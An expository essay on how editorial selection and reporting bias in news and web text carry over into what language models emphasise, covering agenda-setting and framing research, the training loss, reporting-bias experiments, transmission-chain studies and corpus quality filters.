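# How Editorial Selection in Training Text Shapes What Language Models Emphasise

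## Salience, framing and how language models are trained

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, called its corpus. Nearly all of that text reflects choices people made about what to include. Reporters and editors decided which events to cover and what to put first. Corpus builders, the people and programs that collect, filter and weight text for training, then decided which text to keep. Editorial selection means all of these choices, whether a newsroom, a state or a corpus builder makes them. The question is whether a model learns these choices along with the facts, so that its answers emphasise what its sources emphasised.

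Two news reports on the same employment figures show the kind of differences in emphasis that a language model can pick up from its training text. On December 4, 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the number of jobs had fallen by 6,000 in November and that the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) is three sentences long and follows the agency's wording, reporting little change in jobs, unemployment or any major industry. *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, compares the loss of 6,000 jobs with the gain of 86,000 that economists had forecast. It also covers the shrinking labour force, the gains and losses by industry, and what the Democrats, who were about to take control of Congress, might do about jobs.

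The facts in the two articles agree, apart from a minor difference over whether a rate that moved by a tenth of a point "holds" or "fell". Selection is the choice of which facts to include. Xinhua's article includes the fall of 178,000 in the labour force, but Newsroom America's does not. Neither article includes the downward revision of 78,000 to the September and October job figures, or the 3 percent growth in hourly wages over a year in which prices rose 3.7 percent. Rainey (2026) reported both in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

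Emphasis is the prominence given to each included fact through headline, order and length. It can vary even when the copy is identical. AP's *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026) and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) open with the same sentence about stalled hiring, but the PBS headline goes on to mention weak wage growth and leaves out the fall in unemployment.

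Framing is selection and emphasis that favour a particular reading, here "nothing much happened" or "things went wrong". Neither reading is the neutral default. A change of 6,000 can reasonably be reported as no change, because it is well within the payroll survey's sampling error, or as news, because it is 92,000 short of the forecast. The two headlines use different baselines, the standards for judging whether something is large, small or skewed. One economist whom Rainey quotes even called the report "Awesomely strong", arguing that an economy at full employment has few idle people left to hire.

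### Gatekeeping, agenda-setting and framing

Communication researchers studied such choices long before language models existed. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964, reprinted from 1950) followed the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. For a week in February 1949, this editor, "Mr. Gates", kept all the agency copy he did not use and, after each shift, wrote on it why he had rejected it. He received about 12,000 column inches and printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. Gatekeeping is this process of letting some stories through and holding others back. White stressed that a story passes several gates, from the reporter through the rewrite desk and the bureau to the wire editor, and can be stopped at any of them.

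White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective, and some of the notes are personal ("he's too Red", "Propaganda"), but the overall tally is more mixed. Of 1,333 notes, 423 rejected the event itself as not worth reporting, while the other 910 were mostly about space, timing, distance or a better version of the same story. A study of one editor over one week can't establish how subjective news selection is in general. For training data, the amount of copy discarded matters more, because copy that every such editor rejects never reaches a page that a corpus builder could later collect.

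Agenda-setting is the finding that issues prominent in the news tend to become the issues its audience thinks important. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw looked for this effect in the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, to name the two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were talking about. Over nearly the same weeks, they coded coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news, counting major items (long or prominently placed) separately from minor ones. The correlation between how much the media stressed each issue and how often voters named it was .967 for major items and .979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

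Those numbers are startling but less conclusive than they look. The correlation is across issues, not voters, and the published tables name only five issues, so one or two heavily covered ones can account for much of it. The correlation also doesn't show who influenced whom. Voters and editors might both have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been giving readers what already interested them. McCombs and Shaw conceded that they had not proved agenda-setting, but they answered both objections. They argued that few voters could follow a national campaign except through the media, and that other studies had found that journalists and their audiences differ sharply over what is newsworthy. Also, five of the nine sources were national and none of the rest came from Chapel Hill, so they were unlikely to be tailoring their coverage to its voters. These replies are sensible,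 but they rest on plausibility, because the study didn't test whether changing what voters read changed which issues they considered important.

Researchers later studied emphasis on the parts of a subject as well as on the subject itself. McCombs, Llamas and colleagues (1997), in *Candidate Images in Spanish Elections*, distinguish objects, such as an issue or a candidate, from the attributes of those objects. The second level of agenda-setting is the transfer of emphasis on attributes from the news to the public, as when the news makes one aspect of unemployment prominent as well as unemployment itself. After the Spanish regional and municipal elections of May 1995, the researchers asked 299 voters in Pamplona what they would tell a friend who knew nothing about the candidates, and compared the answers with fifteen days of news and political advertising.

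Only seven of the sixteen correlations were significant, even at a lenient threshold of .10. The strongest, .88, linked the tone of one newspaper to the tone of voters' remarks about candidates for the regional parliament, but McCombs and colleagues acknowledged that people may have chosen a paper they agreed with. Voters differed from the newspapers on personality, which made up 68 percent of their remarks about these candidates, compared with 32 percent in newspaper stories. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, noted that the turn to attributes had moved the field closer to the study of framing.

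Studies of language models still draw on the definition of framing in Entman's *Framing* (1993). A writer frames a subject by making some aspects of it more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not do all four, and what it omits can matter as much as what it includes. Xinhua's article contains a fair amount of framing by this definition. It presents weak job creation as the problem, cites an expert who points to unpredictable prices that make employers afraid to hire, and gives job incentives and training programmes as remedies. Xinhua also quotes an economist who thought recent job growth was enough to keep unemployment from rising. Entman would not count that as balance, because he distinguishes scattering a few opposing facts through a text from making a rival interpretation equally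 prominent.

Entman's clearest evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72 percent chose the programme certain to save 200. When they gave the number of deaths, 22 percent chose the same programme, now described as certain to let 400 die. Only the wording changed, so the wording caused the shift. Neither the Chapel Hill study nor the Pamplona study isolates a cause as cleanly.

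Emotional language is easy to mistake for framing. *Decoding News Narratives* (Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2024) counts a headline as framed when it stresses some aspects of an event and plays down others to steer the reader, so emotional wording alone does not qualify. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that did best in the paper's tests on unfamiliar topics, tended to make this mistake. Its results also depended on how the question was worded. One rewording lowered its F1 score for spotting framed headlines, which penalises both misses and false alarms, from 65 to 47 out of 100. GPT-4 is now an old model, but researchers often use one model to grade another's text, and a grader that made the same mistake would report framing in text that is only emotional.

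### From published text to a trained model

Training begins with collecting text. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and save the pages they reach, unless a site blocks them. Developers add books, scientific papers, computer code and archives they license from publishers. Other programs then strip out menus, advertisements and page layout, sort the documents by language and remove duplicates. Quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that score documents, discard much of what remains. Finally, developers set the data mixture, the share of the corpus that each source, topic or format gets.

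Training text loses some of the emphasis that editors gave the original stories. McCombs and Shaw counted a newspaper story as major partly by its place on the page and the width of its headline, and conversion to plain text removes both. It preserves the wording of the headline, the order of the paragraphs, the length of the article and the number of separate articles on the subject. Removing duplicates weakens that last signal, since a wire story that two hundred papers chose to print may appear in the corpus only once.

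Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, turns the corpus into a base model. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

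The way training loss is calculated gives a reason to expect emphasis to carry over from the training text to the model. Suppose that after a certain opening about a jobs report, 70 percent of the texts in the corpus continue with payrolls and 30 percent with wages. If the model assigns probability p to payrolls and the rest to wages, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7, so the best prediction matches the proportions in the text. The formula has no term for how important payrolls are or how many people lost their jobs. However, real openings seldom repeat word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar ones and may not preserve the proportions.

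A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it first on example answers written by people or other models, and then on preferences. Raters, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score the result instead.

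Post-training directly affects what a model emphasises, because the example answers and the raters' judgements reflect habits about what to put first, how much to write and whether to include the other side. Web search can also affect emphasis, since many assistants search before they answer and the pages they find have their own emphasis. If an assistant's answer about November's jobs figures leads with the missed forecast, the cause may be pretraining, raters who like a strong opening, or the top search result.

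### Signs of salience and a test for inheritance

Salience is the prominence that a text or a model gives one topic, argument or aspect relative to others. Saying that a model treats something as salient need not imply that it has beliefs or concerns, since the phrase can refer to things a researcher can count. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the researcher asks the same question many times and records the mention rate, the share of answers that raise the topic. Within those answers, the researcher can record how early the topic appears and how many words it gets. The researcher can also check whether the topic still appears when the answer is limited to 50 words instead of 200, since a short limit forces a choice. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) builds all of these signs into measures for contested questions. The signs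 can conflict, and an argument may fill half an answer only because the model is rejecting it.

These counts don't show where the emphasis came from. If a model talks mostly about payrolls in a country whose newspapers write mostly about payrolls, the match alone doesn't show that the model got its emphasis from the newspapers, which is the same problem as in the Chapel Hill study. To show that a model inherited its emphasis, researchers have to show that emphasis in the output changes with emphasis in the training text when the facts, topic and later training stay the same.

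In an ideal experiment, a researcher would write two corpora about the labour market from the same set of facts. Every document in both would contain the payroll, unemployment and wage figures, but corpus A would put payrolls first and give them the most words, while corpus B would do the same for wages. The researcher would train two copies of one model, one on each corpus, give them the same post-training, switch off web search and ask them the same questions. If models inherit emphasis from their training text, the copy trained on A should raise payrolls more often, earlier or at greater length than the copy trained on B, and the gap should widen as the difference in emphasis between the corpora grows.

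Each thing held fixed rules out a rival explanation. If corpus A left out the wage figures, a model that never mentioned them might simply lack the information. That would also be an effect of editorial selection, but on knowledge rather than judgement. If A contained more text about the economy, the difference might come from the amount of material, not from how the writers arranged it. If the two copies had different raters, the raters' taste could account for the whole difference.

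Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers usually relax one of the conditions. Some continue training an existing model on slanted text, while others compare versions of a model from before and after a given training stage. Comparing a finished model's answers with press coverage is the cheapest approach, but it rules out the fewest alternative explanations. During a recession, for example, a model and a newspaper may both stress unemployment because of the recession itself.

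### Where a model differs from a news audience

A language model can be compared to a reader whose agenda the press has set, but in one respect it depends more on its text, because it has nothing outside its training data to check that text against. McCombs and Shaw argued that voters had hardly any view of national politics except through the media, but even those voters knew from their own lives what groceries cost and whether a cousin had lost a job.

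The comparison misleads in other respects. Readers choose their newspapers, which is why the .88 in Pamplona is hard to interpret. By contrast, an experimenter can control what a model is trained on, which rules out self-selection. Most readers see the headline and few reach the fourteenth paragraph, so a fact placed there goes mostly unseen. In standard pretraining, every token counts equally toward the loss, so a figure in the last paragraph gets as much weight per token as one in the first. The model can still learn that such figures tend to come last. A voter in October 1968 had that autumn's news in mind, whereas a training corpus mixes many years of text, and any one week's front pages are a tiny part of it.

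Entman held that salience arises between a text and its readers, whose existing ideas can lead them to notice a passing remark or overlook a repeated one, so finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anyone. A model's closest equivalent to those ideas is the rest of its training. But a person asked about the country's problems on two successive days will give roughly the same list, whereas a model trained on opposing frames can reproduce either, depending on how the question is worded. A mention rate therefore depends on the question as well as the model. Unlike most readers' answers, a model's answers also reach large numbers of people, some of whom post them on the web, where the next crawler collects them.

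## How repetition in text becomes emphasis in a model

A model trained to predict text learns how often people write about things, which can differ greatly from how often those things happen. Newsrooms widen this gap by choosing which stories to run, but it exists in nearly all writing.

### The gap between text and the world

News values are the properties that make an event worth reporting. The best-known list comes from Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, whose *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) examined how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Their twelve factors include unexpectedness, negativity, the involvement of powerful countries or people, and whether an event fits into the time between two editions. That last factor explains a lot about health coverage, since arteries narrow over decades, whereas a murder happens overnight. Tony Harcup and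 Deirdre O'Neill revised the list in 2001 after checking it against British newspapers, adding celebrity, entertainment and good news, and again in 2017 to include how likely people are to share a story online. Because the categories overlap, such lists explain a skew in coverage afterwards better than they predict what will reach the front page.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares causes of death with their news coverage. It counts the articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and on the Fox News website that mention each of the twelve leading causes in the United States in 2023, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths but received 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was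 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

The three outlets differed much less from one another than from the death statistics, so balancing liberal and conservative news in a corpus would leave this skew almost unchanged. The counts are of mentions, so they may include articles on counter-terrorism policy that describe no deaths. Our World in Data also doesn't argue that coverage should match mortality, because a newspaper that reported on kidney failure every day would lose its readers. Coverage can also be judged against a baseline other than mortality, such as what has changed since the previous day.

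Text favours the unusual even without an editor. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, gave the name reporting bias to the gap between how often people write about something and how often it occurs. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. People "won the race" six times as often as they "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Their figures for travel allow a direct comparison with the world:

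| | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

Dividing mentions by crashes gives about 7,300 for airplanes and 0.4 for cars, a ratio of about 18,000. Neither number means much alone, because the text covers more than one year's crashes.

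Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. People leave out what their listeners already know, such as that a man has two legs, and they talk about subjects that interest them even when those subjects are rare. The bias also varies by genre, since sports pages and business papers each over-report their own subject, so no single correction would work for every genre.

Mistaken beliefs probably add to the skew. *CogBias* (2026), which turns psychology experiments into tests for language models, cites research in which people overestimated memorable hazards such as homicides and plane crashes. According to Our World in Data, most Americans said in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993 that there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a lot over that period. People with such beliefs also write forum posts and opinion columns, so a corpus with no news reports might still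 overstate crime.

### Why training follows the text

In the jobs-report example, with two possible continuations, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the proportions in the text. The same holds for any number of continuations. Take a context c, such as the opening of a sentence, that occurs many times in the corpus. Let P(x | c) be the share of those occurrences in which token x comes next, and Q(x | c) the probability that the model assigns to x. The average loss in that context, summing over all tokens, is

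L(c) = −Σ P(x | c) log Q(x | c)

which splits into two parts:

L(c) = −Σ P(x | c) log P(x | c) + Σ P(x | c) log [P(x | c) / Q(x | c)]

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how varied the continuations are and does not depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the corpus. Since log t is never greater than t − 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q matches P for every token. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the corpus. Real-world frequencies matter only to the extent that they influenced what people wrote.

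The total loss is the average of L(c) over all contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs. Repetition within a context sets the proportions that the model learns, while repetition of the context itself sets how heavily its errors count in the total loss. Errors in a context that makes up a millionth of the corpus barely change the total, so training may never correct them.

Each text about an event also contributes separately to the loss, even if it repeats another text. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that only 33 percent of online news articles are original. Software can easily remove exact copies, but rewritten ones are harder to detect, so one attack that two hundred sites describe in slightly different words may count nearly two hundred times. A careful reader who noticed that every version came from the same agency report would treat them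 as one source, but the paper argues that models have no such check.

An experiment with old news shows that a low loss means a model closely matches a particular body of text. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained small models of the same design on web pages from 2013, 2016 and 2020, then measured how well each predicted a standard set of news sentences from 2011 or earlier. Models trained on later pages scored worse. The pages from 2020 resembled the test sentences less than the earlier pages did, though they weren't a poorer record of the world.

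### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, heart disease causes 30 percent of deaths and homicide causes 1 percent. The corpus contains 10,000 articles, each about one person's death, of which 6,000 concern homicide, 300 heart disease and 3,700 other causes. It also contains 200 health pages with a sentence naming the leading cause of death. Of these, 196 name heart disease and none names homicide. For simplicity, each cause is assumed to be a single token.

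Given the opening of an article about someone's death, a model that matches the training text assigns a probability of 0.60 to homicide, 0.03 to heart disease and 0.37 to all other causes. Its average loss on that text is 0.78 (using natural logarithms). A model that matched the country's real death rates, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69, would have an average loss of 2.94. Training would push the second model towards the first, even though the second correctly reflects how people in the country die.

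In this corpus, the words "The leading cause of death is" occur only on the health pages, so the best prediction for what follows is heart disease, with probability 0.98. Homicide appears in twelve times as many documents as heart disease, but this doesn't affect the prediction, because the homicide articles don't contain those words. The same model can therefore state the leading cause of death correctly and write about a murder when a user asks for a story about a death. The two responses are consistent, and the choice of murder isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a story usually wants something out of the ordinary.

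Many questions fall between these two cases. Suppose a user asks what people in the country die of, in words that resemble both the articles and the health pages. If w is the weight on the articles, an ideal predictor assigns a probability of 0.60w to homicide and 0.03w + 0.98(1 − w) to heart disease. At w = 0.5, heart disease gets about 50 percent and homicide 30. At w = 0.8, homicide gets 48 percent and heart disease 22. Homicide becomes the more probable answer once w exceeds about 0.63.

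Slightly rewording the question can move w across that line, and so can reweighting the sources in the corpus. With homicide leading 48 to 22, a program that always picks the most probable token would then answer "homicide" every time. Post-training may amplify common choices further. Reward models score answers during post-training, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that most of the ones it tested gave higher scores to more common words.

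A model learns many patterns of emphasis, each tied to a kind of context. A cardiology journal, a tabloid and a parish newsletter stress different things, and a good predictor can imitate all three. In practice, the pattern that matters most is the default, which appears when the user gives no hint about the kind of answer they want. Testing a model's knowledge can't show what it will emphasise, because a model could score perfectly on mortality statistics and still mention homicide first whenever someone asked what makes a city dangerous.

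### Tests of text against the world

Real models only approximate the ideal predictor. To test whether their output reflects how often text mentions something or how often it happens, researchers need cases where the two differ and the true frequency is known. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, estimated how often twenty things happen in an American's life, from blinking to being murdered. They compared these estimates with phrase counts in web text and with scores from three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, for completions of openings such as "The person is".

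All three models were further from reality than the text was, with divergences of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2, compared with 2.94 for the text. Breathing makes up about 24 percent of real events but 0.4 percent of the text counts, 2 percent of BERT's scores and 0.8 percent of RoBERTa's. Being murdered makes up a tiny fraction of a percent of real events but 3 percent of the text counts, 5 percent of BERT's scores and 8 percent of RoBERTa's, though only about 0.1 percent of GPT-2's. The models also continued stories sensationally. Given a story in which a man turned on a faucet, the largest GPT-2 wrote in one sample that his blood sprayed everywhere.

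Given the training loss, we should expect newsworthy completions of "The person is", and Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores aren't estimates of frequency. Their claim that models amplify the bias is more surprising but less secure, because they counted different text from what the models learned from. Their results are also weak evidence about the influence of particular sources. BERT completed "The person" with "died" or "dies" 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for RoBERTa, and Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT picked this up from Wikipedia's many biographies of dead people. But their table of all twenty events shows the opposite pattern, with dying at 17 percent for RoBERTa and only 4 percent for BERT.

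*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models rejected impossible events but were worse at telling unlikely events from likely ones. This may be because people write about unlikely events so often.

Colour makes a cleaner test because people agree that ripe bananas are yellow, but in Google's corpus of books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate how often 521 objects come in each of eleven colours, then had fourteen text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The models' colour rankings correlated at about 63 with the counts in books and at only 40 to 43 with the human ratings (100 is perfect agreement). For objects with one usual colour, the best model named it 43 percent of the time. Choosing the colour that most often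 precedes the object's name in books was right 44 percent of the time.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models on the same objects and got a very different result. On objects with one usual colour, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 82 percent and the largest version of Google's PaLM scored 81 percent with five worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, they scored 71 and 53 percent. Across all objects, GPT-3's correlation with the book counts rose from 42 to 57 as the model grew, then fell to 56 in the largest version.

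Large models may still depend on their training text but make better use of it. Liu and colleagues point out that their prompt contained the word "most", and that writers who mention unusual colours may rarely use that word. A model that uses the whole prompt could then learn the right colour from text, even though counts of neighbouring words don't reveal it. In terms of the loss, the proportions of words that follow a long context can be accurate where those that follow a short one aren't. If this is the explanation, scale corrects the answers to direct questions but needn't change what a model writes about when a user asks for a story.

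Word frequency still affects newer models. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tested how well four small models from the Llama and Qwen families put their own internal representations into words. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between how often colours appear in text multiplied the odds of a biased colour answer by 5.7 to 9.3. But frequency alone predicted individual errors poorly, scoring about 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) also found that models judging whether one statement follows from another did better when the right answer agreed with word-frequency patterns, and that further training on this task strengthened the effect.

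Estimates of risk are closer to editorial judgement than colours are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 models. The mean estimate was 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Human experts do not agree this closely. In 88 percent of answers, the main cause given was loss of control over AI.

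Models that learned from much the same text could well agree like this. Training models on other models' answers would also produce agreement. The spread between models shrank from 5.5 percentage points among older ones to 3.4 among newer ones, which fits either explanation. Nobody knows the true risk, so the result can't show that the text made the models' answers wrong. Causes of death would make a better test, because official statistics supply the right answers.

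### What models keep when they retell a story

Retelling experiments give a model all the facts and measure which ones it keeps, so ignorance can't explain an omission. Psychologists have long used a laboratory version of the telephone game, in which each person passes on the story they received from the previous person. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took material from five such studies of people and gave it to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it for a shorter summary and allowed it to omit information. They fed each summary back in with the same prompt, for three rounds in all, and ran each chain five times.

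ChatGPT's summaries favoured the same kinds of content as people's retellings. They kept statements about threats more often than other statements, by 52 percentage points, and social information more often than nonsocial, by 32 points. They also kept negative events more often than positive ones, by 12 points, and details that fit gender stereotypes more often than those that didn't, by 6 points. The summaries mostly turned ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, into negative ones. In summaries of two invented creation myths, ChatGPT kept negative, social and biologically strange material more often than the rest, by 8 points. Most of the change came in the first round, so a single summary is enough to produce the effect.

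Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a model's bias can only come from its training material, because it has no evolved attention or memory. If they mean the pretraining corpus, the claim goes too far, since ChatGPT had also been through post-training. The task matters too. In the threat experiment, they asked ChatGPT to help a friend who wanted to buy a product, in one case a running shoe whose straps can cause sprained ankles. A summary for that friend should keep the risk of injury and drop the smell of the fabric, so common sense could account for this effect, the largest of the five. It accounts less easily for the stereotype effect, but that was the smallest. ChatGPT also kept more gossip than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well.

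Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, using 100 steps and 100 repetitions. They asked the model to pass on "the important parts" and used new texts, so this is a related test, not a replication. One set of texts gave four arguments about a policy dispute. Strong arguments, those that come readily to mind and seem relevant, kept 25 percent of their key terms on average, compared with 14 percent for weak ones. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally. When each argument went through a chain alone, the strong ones' advantage mostly disappeared. Arguments that come readily to mind are probably also common in text, which would fit a frequency explanation, but Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't measure how common they were.

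Ghafouri and Ferrara's results on emotion complicate the earlier finding that models favour negative content. In posts about changing jobs, anger was still the main emotion after 100 retellings in 94 percent of chains and anxiety in 96 percent, but disgust in only 4 percent. They then asked the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader. Anger remained in 59 percent of cases and anxiety in 27 percent, and most of the others became hopeful. This single rewrite changed these two emotions more often than the 100 retellings had, which suggests that the model has learned a way of addressing people. Ghafouri and Ferrara attribute this to training for helpfulness, although they didn't test a base model to check.

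### What weakens the link

A model can learn a true frequency from relatively few documents if they state it outright, as the 200 health pages do in the worked example. Ordinary writing also contains indirect evidence about what is normal. Gordon and Van Durme note that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes often hurt people. Shwartz and Choi tried using sentences of the second kind to help early models choose the more likely outcome of an event. Adding them usually made the choices slightly worse, partly because the models were largely insensitive to negation. The larger models' success with "most" suggests that they use such clues better.

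Scale helps less when writers leave something out almost entirely. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines models that learn from images and their captions. These models learn colours easily because colours combine predictably with objects, so examples of black shoes help a model recognise a black horse. Relations in time are harder because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Only 0.2 percent of the data covers such relations, whereas the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent of captions. Text-only models may have the same trouble with subjects that journalists ignore, if those subjects don't resemble anything they do cover.

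More text does not always help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) compared how often names appear in Arabic and English web text with how well models find those names in a passage. The models did best on names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 appearances and worse on rarer and more common ones. The study measured skill rather than emphasis, but it shows that the effects of repetition need not grow steadily with the number of appearances.

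A model may learn nothing about a topic that rarely appears in its training text. Suppose a corpus contains three articles about contaminated water in one county and three thousand about a murder there. The model may have learned about the water but seldom mention it, or it may never have learned about it, because three articles contribute so little to the total loss. In either case, the model would not mention the water when asked an open question about the county's problems. A direct question about the water would distinguish the two cases, but only someone who already knew about the contamination would think to ask.

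## How corpus builders choose the text: filters, mixtures and access

Corpus builders discard most of the text that crawlers collect. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) began with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of a large part of the web. Removing duplicates, and garbled pages caught by fixed rules, left 200 billion. Quality filters then chose 30 billion for training, less than 2 percent of the original. The study kept so little partly because its models were small and needed little text. White's wire editor, by comparison, printed about a tenth of the copy he received.

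These choices change how often a topic appears in the corpus, which could affect what models emphasise, but studies of filtering haven't yet tested for this effect. They measure which pages survive filtering, or how well a trained model does on standard tests, but not which topics appear in a model's answers to open questions.

### How a quality filter works

To make a quality filter, a corpus builder chooses reference texts to represent good writing and takes a random sample of crawled pages for comparison. Software turns each document into a list of numbers, for instance by counting its words and short phrases. The builder then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and the classifier gives any new page a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles the reference texts. The builder sets a cut-off and keeps the pages above it, such as the top 15 percent. Some builders instead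 keep each page with a probability that depends on its score, so a few low-scoring pages get through.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for its 2020 model, GPT-3. They trained this classifier on 240 million words each of reference text and crawled pages, and it sorted new documents correctly 92 percent of the time.

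A perfect classifier would give page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of drawing that page from the reference texts and p_web(x) is the probability of drawing it from the crawl. Suppose news reports make up 5 percent of the reference texts and 9 percent of the crawl. A page that the classifier recognises only as a news report then scores 5/14, or 0.36. If encyclopedia articles make up 20 percent of the reference texts and 4 percent of the crawl, a page recognisable only as one of those scores 0.83. The formula has no term for whether a page is accurate or important.

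Instead of choosing reference texts, a builder can prompt a large language model to rate pages. Rating billions of pages would cost too much, so the builder has the large model rate a sample and trains a small classifier to imitate those ratings, a method called distillation. The standard of quality then comes from the wording of the prompt and how the large model interprets it.

### From Reddit links to GPT-4 conversations

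For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected the web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText, a public imitation of this dataset, supplied 75 percent of its documents. The five largest domains were those of the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were men and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29. A mostly young and mostly male group therefore selected from what newsrooms had already chosen to publish.

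GPT-3's filter used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as reference texts. For its first LLaMA models, Meta used the pages that Wikipedia articles cite (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024, *AboutMe*).

Two widely used filters from 2024 rely on language models instead. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small classifier trained to predict how Meta's Llama-3-70B would rate a web page's educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The filter from DCLM, an open project for comparing training data, keeps text that resembles a reference set. Most of that set is conversations with GPT-4, and the rest comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Builders who use these filters no longer depend mainly on what people chose to share or cite.

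Commercial developers seldom describe their filters in enough detail for anyone to reproduce them, so the evidence comes from open corpora and from reconstructions like the one by Gururangan and colleagues.

### Whose pages the older filters kept

Gururangan and colleagues ran their rebuilt filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They chose student papers because these vary in subject and region within a single genre, and because they could match each school's address to census data. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher. Each effect was small. A doubling of local home values went with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score, as did an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14 percent of the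 variation between schools.

Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. A corpus builder who used this filter to raise the quality of student journalism would mostly increase the share of articles about elections and sport.

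The scores also did not match other standards of quality. Gururangan and colleagues compared 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable with 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in the filter's scores. For essays by learners of English, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with examiners' grades but varied widely with the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below both Pulitzer-winning nonfiction and amateur fan fiction. This last result probably reflects genre more than merit, since verse is presumably rare in the reference texts.

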